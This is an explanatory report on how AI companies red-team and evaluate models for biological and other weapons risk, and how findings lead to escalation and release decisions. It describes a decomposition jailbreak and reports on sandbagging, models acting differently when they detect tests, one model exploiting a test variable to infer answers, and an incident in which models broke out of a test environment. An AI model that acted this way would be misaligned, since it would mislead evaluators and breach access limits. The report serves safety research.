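# Red Teaming and Internal Safety Evaluations as Early Evidence for Escalating AI Risks

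## What red teaming, internal evaluation and escalation are

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI model do something harmful. AI companies do it before they release a new model. They also run or commission internal safety evaluations, which are repeatable tests that measure a dangerous ability, a harmful tendency or the strength of a safeguard. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filters that block certain answers, or account bans. When testers or reviewers find something they don't have the authority to settle, they escalate it, which means passing it to people inside or outside the company who do.

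Most companies' safety policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and models that act with too much autonomy, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field drawing on experts from more than 30 countries. A hypothetical biological case shows how red teaming, internal evaluation and escalation work together.

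### From a test to an escalation

Suppose a company is a month away from releasing a language model. It has hired a microbiologist to spend a week trying to get the model to help her grow a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses all her direct requests. On the fourth day, she breaks the request into small troubleshooting questions, like those a vaccine laboratory might ask. Over a long conversation, the model gives her most of what it had refused to provide when she asked directly.

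That is red teaming, and it yields a transcript of one person finding one way through. Nobody knows yet how often it works, so the company's evaluation staff write 300 conversations on the same pattern and run them on three versions of the system. The first is a helpful-only model, which the company has trained to answer without refusing so that the staff can measure what the model is able to do. It gives useful help in 240 of the 300 conversations. The version meant for customers, which has had refusal training, gives useful help in 45. When the blocking filters are switched on as well, 6 get through. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the same order of work, in which red teaming finds the risks and more systematic tests then measure how common they are and how well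 the safeguards work.

Even if a model helps in 240 conversations, a search engine might do nearly as well. The important measure is therefore uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. To measure it directly, researchers can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only web search, then compare how many steps of a laboratory protocol each group completes.

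The staff take their figures to the people who decide on the release, who compare them with a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, set by the company in advance, at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In this case the staff cannot show that a novice would get real uplift, but they cannot rule it out either. Bengio and colleagues report that several real companies were in this position in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards. The invented company does the same. It adds a monitor, a program (often itself a language model) that checks requests and answers for harmful content. It judges the residual risk, meaning the risk it believes remains with the safeguards in place, to be acceptable. Then it publishes a system card, the document that reports its tests and safeguards, and puts the model on sale. The requests and answers that pass through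 the model from then on are called live traffic, or production.

Seven weeks later the monitor flags a conversation. A reviewer opens it and finds a series of innocent-looking laboratory questions with good answers. Company policy lists substantive help with a dangerous pathogen as a trigger, which is an observation specified in advance that obliges someone to act. So the reviewer has to escalate, and whom he tells depends on what he thinks went wrong.

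### Three questions a test can ask

The three counts in the example answer three questions, and it is easy to read one as if it were another.

The 240 bear on whether the model can do it. The Frontier Model Forum calls such tests maximal capability evaluations. Testers use whatever helps, including further training and extra tools, to find the upper limit of an ability before any safeguards are added. The main concern is that the result will underestimate the ability. Testers may lack skill or time, and in experiments models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

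The 45 measure whether a model will do it when someone asks or presses. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). Tendencies shift with wording and pressure. They may also shift with the setting, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and a model that does so may behave better during the test. For requests like the microbiologist's, this question overlaps with the next one, about safeguards, because refusal training is itself a safeguard. When a model does something nobody requested, such as deceiving its user during an ordinary task, there is no request to refuse, so evaluators need to measure the tendency itself.

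The figure of 6 out of 300 measures how well the safeguards work in the whole system that customers use. The Forum advises developers to test safeguards again whenever they train the model further, add a tool or build the model into a larger product. Strictly, then, the figure applies only to one model with one set of filters, tested against one pattern of attack.

If a company published only the 6, readers couldn't tell whether the model was weak or was strong but behind a good filter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that results with the safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around them. A red team's failure to find a problem is also poor evidence that there is none, because what the team finds depends on who is on it, how many attempts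 its members make and what tools the model has.

### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

Company staff run most of the tests and have the most access, including to the model's internals, intermediate versions, filters and earlier results. Hired experts bring knowledge that the staff lack, and usually test an unreleased version of the model by conversing with it. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research serve as outside evaluators. Government institutes, the best known of which is the UK AI Security Institute, do similar work, and officials with security clearance can handle the parts that involve national security.

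Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluators' access into three kinds: black-box (the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers), grey-box (the evaluator can see some of the model's internals, or train it further on chosen data) and white-box (the evaluator can see all of the internals). Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a helpful-only version. They also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had about a week. In that time evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They may also have to trust the company's word, as METR did in one evaluation when it relied on OpenAI's statement that the company's internal results did not contradict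 METR's own. Companies have reasons to limit access, since an evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways past the filters.

In a newer arrangement, outside evaluators work inside the AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken out of a test environment and into another firm's systems. Even there, the investigators could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more access of this kind. For now, outside evaluators usually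 test a model before its release and cannot see its live traffic afterwards.

### Three things that may need escalating

The reviewer with the flagged conversation may be looking at a dangerous user. The useful steps are then to suspend the account, read its history, and consider a referral, which is a company's report to the police about a particular user. The case goes to investigators and lawyers, who may pass it to the police. Whether the model helped matters little, because someone who asks forty times for help with a pathogen may still be worth reporting even if the safeguards worked and the model refused every time.

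A failing safeguard is a different kind of problem, because the method works for anyone who finds it, and suspending one customer doesn't fix it. The engineers who maintain the filters need the transcript even if the customer meant no harm. Rival developers may also need a warning, since the same method may work on their models. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange this sort of information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Those categories are close to the three things a reviewer might escalate, but by "threats" the Forum means attempts to break into or manipulate the models themselves, and a customer who wants a pathogen doesn't fit that description well.

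The model may also be more capable than the company rated it. If the answers in the flagged conversation are better than anything the helpful-only version gave the testers, the release decision rested on a wrong estimate. A ban or a new filter doesn't correct that estimate, so the people who approved the release have to reconsider the decision. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed what a company might do after a bad result from tests on a released model: update the safeguards, tighten security, limit access for a time, or roll back the release. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns raised by embedded evaluators go first to a senior employee accountable for safety, then to the board or a similar oversight body, and finally to a government body if those fail to act.

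One conversation can raise all three matters at once, and a reviewer who picks the wrong one may send the conversation to people who can do nothing about the others. The reviewer must also choose without knowing the outcome, because a developer can see that its model gave help with a weapon but not what the user did next. For that reason, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that help with CBRN weapons should be escalated immediately, whether or not anyone can confirm harm.

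Escalation is also narrower than some related terms. The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident response" for containing a problem and recovering from it, which the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead. "Incident reporting" means formally notifying a government body about an event that meets set criteria. An escalation may lead to either or neither.

### Where the practice came from

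The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the formal use of the term to the American military of the 1960s, whose analysts used it for the side that played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems and report the weaknesses, and the commercial computer security industry adopted the practice in the 1990s.

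*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended that AI developers adopt red teaming. The method became widely known with GPT-4. In 2022 and early 2023, before releasing the model, OpenAI had outside experts in biological risk, computer security and other fields try to get it to behave harmfully. In summer 2023, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas held the largest public AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

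In 2023 developers began publishing policies that tie test results to actions, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found the same basic structure in each policy it examined: capability thresholds, evaluations to show whether a model is approaching them, and stronger safeguards if it is. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025.

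Majumdar and colleagues think the AI industry adopted only part of the older practice. They say a red team's job was to challenge a plan from its conception, whereas AI companies mostly attack a finished model. They call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the company tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, puts fixes in place and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. They do not expect the company to deal with every risk that a red team finds.

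### A known risk that nobody recognises

The loop can break simply because two teams file their records differently. In the reviewer's case, the microbiologist had found the same method of attack three months earlier, but the evaluation team filed her transcript by model version and test. A different team sorts the queue of flagged conversations by account and date. The reviewer has no reason to look for the transcript and no obvious way to find it, so he suspends the customer and closes the case. The filter stays the same, the next customer with the same idea also gets through, and nobody tells the people who accepted the residual risk that it has turned up in live traffic.

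Outsiders can't easily establish how often this happens at real companies, and the evidence for the split between teams is indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, which assigns the tracking of advanced attackers to the company's threat intelligence, trust and safety, and insider threat teams. The policy scores 25% on escalation procedures, for mentioning that they exist. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has response plans specific to AI safety incidents, thresholds for escalation, staff on call, and coordination between research, safety, legal and other teams. This more coordinated system would help the invented reviewer if the person on call could also search the testers' findings.

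The research literature has much the same division. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defines incident monitoring as starting after release and excludes red teaming from it. It also lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Gomez and colleagues come closer to an answer. Their procedure for deciding which incidents need international attention includes checking whether a new incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, so that several small events can count together as a large one. But the check covers only earlier incidents, and a weakness that a tester found before release and that had hurt nobody would not ordinarily count as one. When a customer first exploited that weakness, it would therefore look like a new problem.

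*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after release as partly a comparison of real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis, which requires being able to find that analysis. Many industries keep a risk register, a single list of known risks with an owner and a plan for each. An AI company could enter its red-team findings there alongside its live incidents. The entry for the microbiologist's finding would then need to use words that a reviewer would think to search for seven weeks after release, with only a customer's conversation to go on.

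## How tests before release detect help with weapons of mass destruction

Before running any tests, developers write a threat model, which describes who might use the system to make a weapon, how they would do it, and which step would stop them without help. Testers then check whether the model helps people get past that step. Some tests are written exams for the model, which testers can rerun on every new version. In others, experts or volunteers work with the model for days.

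OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a good example because the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers nearly the whole sequence. GPT-5 is a family of models, and the biology results mostly concern gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model.

### Who might do it, and where they would get stuck

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5 has two pathways. In the first, a novice uses the model to acquire or make a known biological agent and deploy it. In the second, an expert uses the model for help with creating, modifying and deploying one. OpenAI's capability threshold refers to the novice. Experts raised the second pathway while OpenAI was developing the threat model, and the company also added safeguards against it.

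The most important part of the threat model is the assumption about where an attacker would get stuck. OpenAI's best guess, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that a novice would get stuck on laboratory work, especially on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the skills and tricks that nobody writes down. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and most of its testing depends on it. If novices would instead fail earlier, for example at obtaining materials, a model could pass every troubleshooting test and add little danger. And if planning were the main obstacle, a model could do poorly on those tests and still add danger by helping novices plan.

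Materials may be less of an obstacle than they were. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment. As those barriers fall, know-how accounts for more of the remaining difficulty.

OpenAI expects the bottlenecks for an expert trying to develop something new to include coming up with creative ideas and designing novel pathogens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes nearly the same distinction between known and new weapons. A model reaches level CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

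OpenAI used its threat model to build a taxonomy that sorts biological content by danger. "Biological weaponization" covers help that hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose, such as evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. "High risk dual use biology" covers any real help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent. It is called "dual use" because a vaccine project might need the same help. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do the laboratory work. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all weaponization requests and to keep detailed, actionable help out of its answers on dual-use topics. It built its live filters on the same categories.

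The invented microbiologist's troubleshooting questions would fall under high-risk dual use, a category in which a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. OpenAI concedes that experts do not fully agree on where to draw the boundaries, and says its policy errs toward blocking too much.

### Exams for the model

The simplest tests check whether the model contains the information at all. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work, wrote long-form questions on five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. An earlier OpenAI model, whose marking a biosecurity expert had checked, graded the answers. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 seemed able to pull together information on all five stages. The test did not measure how much the model would help someone beyond what they could do without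 it, or whether a novice would know what to ask.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, compared GPT-5 with human experts on several exams. On its Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and the experts, who each answered questions matched to their own field, scored 22.6%. The scores were 53.7% and 30.8% on human pathogens, and 48.0% and 32.4% on molecular biology. The experts' low virology scores partly reflect strict marking, since each question lists four to ten statements and an answer earns credit only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. The result shows that the model can beat specialists at a hard exam in their own subject, but not that it could help someone make a weapon.

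Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the supposed bottleneck. For one such test, OpenAI adapted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a public question set. Each question contains a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added and a description of the bad result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. Every model in the GPT-5 system card scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Because the protocols are public, the correct versions may have been in the models' training data, which would make their low scores stronger evidence that they troubleshoot poorly.

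Another set, written with Gryphon Scientific and never published, has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The writers meant the answers to be obscure to anyone who hadn't worked in the field or tried the protocol. All the models beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD experts. None beat 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to combine open-ended questions with unpublished material. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory, changing several steps in any that were based on a published version. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about experiments that fail because of a realistic mistake. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Among twelve people, that is roughly the third-best score, so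 replacing a couple of them could have changed the threshold. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, beating o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, by one percentage point, or less than two of the 156 questions. OpenAI also warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when a test has few questions.

### Tasks with tools

Making a weapon would take a long series of steps, which exam questions with short answers don't test. Evaluators try to capture some of that process with agent tasks, in which they give the model a goal and software tools and let it work on its own.

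SecureBio gave the helpful-only version of GPT-5 several such tasks. The model scored 0.975 out of 1 at designing DNA fragments. When the designs also had to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use, it scored 0.579, somewhat above the 0.493 of o3's helpful-only version. It scored 0.15 at writing instructions for a laboratory robot, below the 0.22 of human experts. The released version of GPT-5 refused every prompt in these tasks and in SecureBio's long-form tests.

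Yet the released version had refused few or none of the exam questions, because a virology exam looks like ordinary science.

A helpful-only version's score is not a reliable upper limit on what the model can do. The helpful-only version scored 37.7% on the virology exam, compared with 41.4% for the released model, and 42.9% on human pathogens, compared with 53.7%. The gap may exist because SecureBio tested versions from different dates in July 2025, or because the training that removes refusals may damage other abilities.

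All of these tasks take place on a computer, and a high score may reflect an ability of little practical use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model from June 2026, says the helpful-only version set a new record on the screening task by reliably finding a known way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio's experts thought the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The score alone would not have shown this, which is one reason SecureBio also has its virologists and molecular biologists question each model by hand. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks but still needed a human's judgement.

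### Refusal tests and expert attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-5's refusal training on two sets of difficult prompts and measured the share of answers that were "not unsafe", which includes harmless general answers as well as refusals. The first set came from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who had tried to extract what the model was trained to withhold. On these prompts, 92.1% of GPT-5's answers were not unsafe, compared with 82.9% of o3's. The second set resembled live traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it heavily to leave mainly dual-use and weaponization requests. GPT-5 scored 95.7% on this set and o3 scored 89.9%.

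OpenAI chose these prompts because they were hard, so the 7.9% unsafe rate does not apply to GPT-5's answers in general, or even to its answers about biology. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 50,000 resembled these prompts, that rate would mean roughly one unsafe conversation in 630,000 before any filter acted. A determined attacker, however, can keep sending hard prompts until one works. On the same difficult material, GPT-5's training failed less than half as often as o3's. OpenAI treats the remaining 7.9% as the share of cases where it relies on its filters. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users did get step-by-step guides after release.

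OpenAI also hired people to red team its models, because a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to a model's answers. In one exercise, red teamers who held or were studying for PhDs tried to get harmful biological help from GPT-5 and o3 side by side, and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 53.2% to 66.9%, so the improvement is probably real but may be small.

In another exercise, 19 biologists with PhDs spent ten days and about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and submitted 46 reports. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its filter would have blocked all three. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples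 from these reports and found that its filter would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors.

The UK AI Security Institute got further and found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI was patching it when the system card was published. The institute's testers had seen the monitor's design, the policy on biological content and the monitor models' written reasoning, none of which is public. OpenAI says an outsider working towards the same jailbreak would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. OpenAI may be right, but the red-team exercise did not test this prediction on a real attacker.

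Testing before release can lead a developer to change a model quickly. SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. It refused 2.1% of requests on the screening task, whereas earlier models tested without filters had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and still helped with the method, which an attacker could then have applied to something harmful. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, including one that refused every request even with the filters off. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem.

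### Uplift trials

Only uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. In the biological trials that Anthropic described in September 2025, participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

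Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only group. Anthropic's post does not give the number of participants, so readers can't judge how precise the result is. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic attributes the change to large improvements in the models, which seems likely, although two separate experiments can't confirm it.

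But the trials measure only the quality of a document. Anthropic itself calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attempt would also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

A more recent Anthropic exercise involved experts. The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report from this or any previous model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' opinions and the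 graders' time estimates are weaker evidence of uplift than the 2025 trials because they concern what would have happened without the model, and people who have just spent two days with a tool may not be good judges of how they would have managed without it. The low feasibility scores are harder to dismiss because graders based them on finished work.

### Whether paper tests measure laboratory ability

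The main objection to all this evidence is that biology requires hands-on laboratory skill, much of which is hard to put into words. One example is recognising from a slight visual change that a reaction has reached the right point. If any novice would fail without such skill, a model's ability to answer questions hardly matters.

Anthropic's reply draws on a small laboratory trial from 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

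Anthropic says the trial's result is only a hint, since it involved eight people and easy protocols. If novices can manage basic laboratory work without AI, the need for tacit knowledge protects the public less than the sceptics hope, but the model also has less to add at that stage. Because everyone did well, the trial had little room to show any uplift.

A second reply is that test writers now target tacit knowledge directly, as in TroubleshootingBench. That helps, but an expert has already done part of the work in each question by noticing that something went wrong, deciding which details matter and putting them into words. A novice may not notice the failure at all, or may describe the wrong thing to the model. A model that beats experts on TroubleshootingBench could therefore still be a poor guide for someone with no lab experience.

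A laboratory trial large enough to detect a difference is the sensible way to settle whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Anthropic co-sponsored one through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. It was designed to test whether AI could help non-experts perform expert-level laboratory tasks, and how far people get with the internet alone. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies might change its view of GPT-6 Astra. So far, the evidence is clear that models help people plan on paper, but much weaker that they help novices finish the work. As a precaution, OpenAI rated GPT-5 High, the level that calls for stronger safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help.

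### The newest models, and tests that have worn out

OpenAI still uses most of the tests it ran on GPT-5, so results from later models show how well those tests still work. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on the four tests that OpenAI uses to assess novice-level risk. Because GPT-6 Astra refuses more of these questions than earlier models did, OpenAI also reports what the score would be if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

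| Test | Expert score used as threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passes three of the four tests when refusals are counted as correct. So did its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The tests now do little to inform the decision, since a flagship model and a smaller one get the same result. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge set may be saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to reveal further progress, and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation. It is considering retiring both.

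ProtocolQA is an exception. More than a year after GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra's uncorrected score is still a little below the median scientist's 42%. Models may have a real weakness here, which would matter a good deal if troubleshooting is the bottleneck, or something in the questions or grading may be lowering the scores. OpenAI also describes the 54% human benchmark differently in the two models' cards, as the experts' consensus score in GPT-5's and as their 80th-percentile score in GPT-6 Astra's.

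The tacit-knowledge row shows how much refusals can affect a score, and a later release makes it possible to see how the model performs with fewer of them. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions, against 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and scored 78.3%. Counting its remaining refusals as correct gives 85.0%.

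The same model therefore has four scores on one test, ranging from 63.3% to 90.0%, with the 80% threshold between them. The lowest is an underestimate, because the model could answer many of the questions it refused, and the highest is probably too generous. On a 60-question test, 78.3% is 47 correct answers, one short of the threshold, so whether the model passes depends on how the company scores a few refusals. Counting them as correct is cautious and seems right for a safety test, but it makes the score a poor measure of progress from one model to the next.

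SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. On that basis, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the virology exam and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. The exam still separates these models from GPT-5, which scored 41.4%, but it is no longer very useful for comparing them with people, as GPT-5.6 Sol had already outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had let that model search the web but not the models in the comparison.

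Developers have responded by writing harder tests, mostly to detect help for experts and help with new threats. OpenAI now asks models to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, such as how a change to a protein will affect its function. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four of these tests. The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

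OpenAI retired one protein test partly because some intermediate versions of GPT-6 Astra had used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many correct answers each question had, which was supposed to be secret. OpenAI retired another because it scored designs against a different program's predictions, so a model might have raised its score by copying that program's mistakes.

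Results for GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) reports that scores slipped slightly on the novice-level tests and made small net progress on the expert-level ones. SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others. Sequitur Research, another outside evaluator, found large improvements on a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design the experiment, run the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance, in an advanced, well-equipped simulated facility. This setting is generous for a test of what one person could do with a chatbot, and OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for the result.

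OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to ask a helpful-only version of its model open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI has reasonably withheld the specifics because publishing them could be dangerous, but this means outsiders must rely on two people's judgment without being able to check it.

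thezvi's own explanation for the flat scores is that GPT-6.2 Astra sensed the tests and held back. There is circumstantial support for this, since the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic has the same difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. But a model can recognise a test and still try its best, and a slight fall in score has duller possible causes, such as more refusals or ordinary unevenness between versions. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Testers would need to show that the model does better on the same questions when it has no reason to suspect a test.

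According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The results of the expert exercise fit that judgement, as the model was strong at literature review and computation but poor at telling which ideas were new or which details mattered. Most customers get less help with biology than the experts did, because Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 5. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos.

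### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

Most published CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) evaluations test for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 focuses its CBRN threat models on biology. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together and uses the biological tests as indicators for both, on the grounds that a biological attack could do more harm. This priority is reasonable, but it means that a "biological and chemical" rating contains little direct evidence about chemistry.

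Outsiders can see even less of the testing for nuclear and radiological risks. The capability ratings in the GPT-5 system card cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with no separate nuclear rating. However, Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 for 18 kinds of harm, including helping novices and experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

To mark a model's answer about nuclear weapon design, a tester needs to know the right answer. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government, so a company whose staff lack clearance cannot lawfully compile an answer key. Governments also know more about who is trying to get such weapons and how, as Anthropic notes of threats in general, so they are better placed to write the threat model. Anthropic has therefore worked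 since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, whose specialists test Claude for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency and the company do not publish the detailed results, so readers of the system card cannot check the conclusion.

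## How a test result becomes a risk rating and a release decision

After GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had to judge what the score implied about the model, whether the safeguards were strong enough given that, and whether to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written and published a framework for making such decisions, and each company can revise its own.

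### From the test report to the system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow from start to finish. It sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human. Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement have their own High and Critical thresholds. Nuclear and radiological risks have none, so a worrying result there leads to stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, but not to a rating.

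OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the real capability threshold. It puts the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. The group considers the scores but doesn't have to follow them, and it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.

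If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each kind of harm, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The table shows who can stop a release.

| Step | Who acts | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | OpenAI staff | No |
| Comparison with the threshold | Safety Advisory Group | No, but it can ask for more tests |
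| Safeguards Report | OpenAI staff | No |
| Judgement on the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | No, but it can recommend against release |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | Yes |
| Oversight | The board and its safety committee | Yes, the board can reverse the decision |
| System card | OpenAI publishes it | No, it explains a decision already made |

The advisory group has less power than its place in the process suggests, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but a release doesn't have to wait for its approval, so the reversal may come after customers have the model.

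At the invented company from the start of this report, the 240 conversations in which the helpful-only model gave useful help would belong in the Capabilities Report, and the 45 and the 6 in the Safeguards Report. The microbiologist's transcript has no obvious place in either. If nobody thought it noteworthy enough to include, the chief executive would accept the residual risk without knowing how the attack worked.

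### Levels at Anthropic and Google

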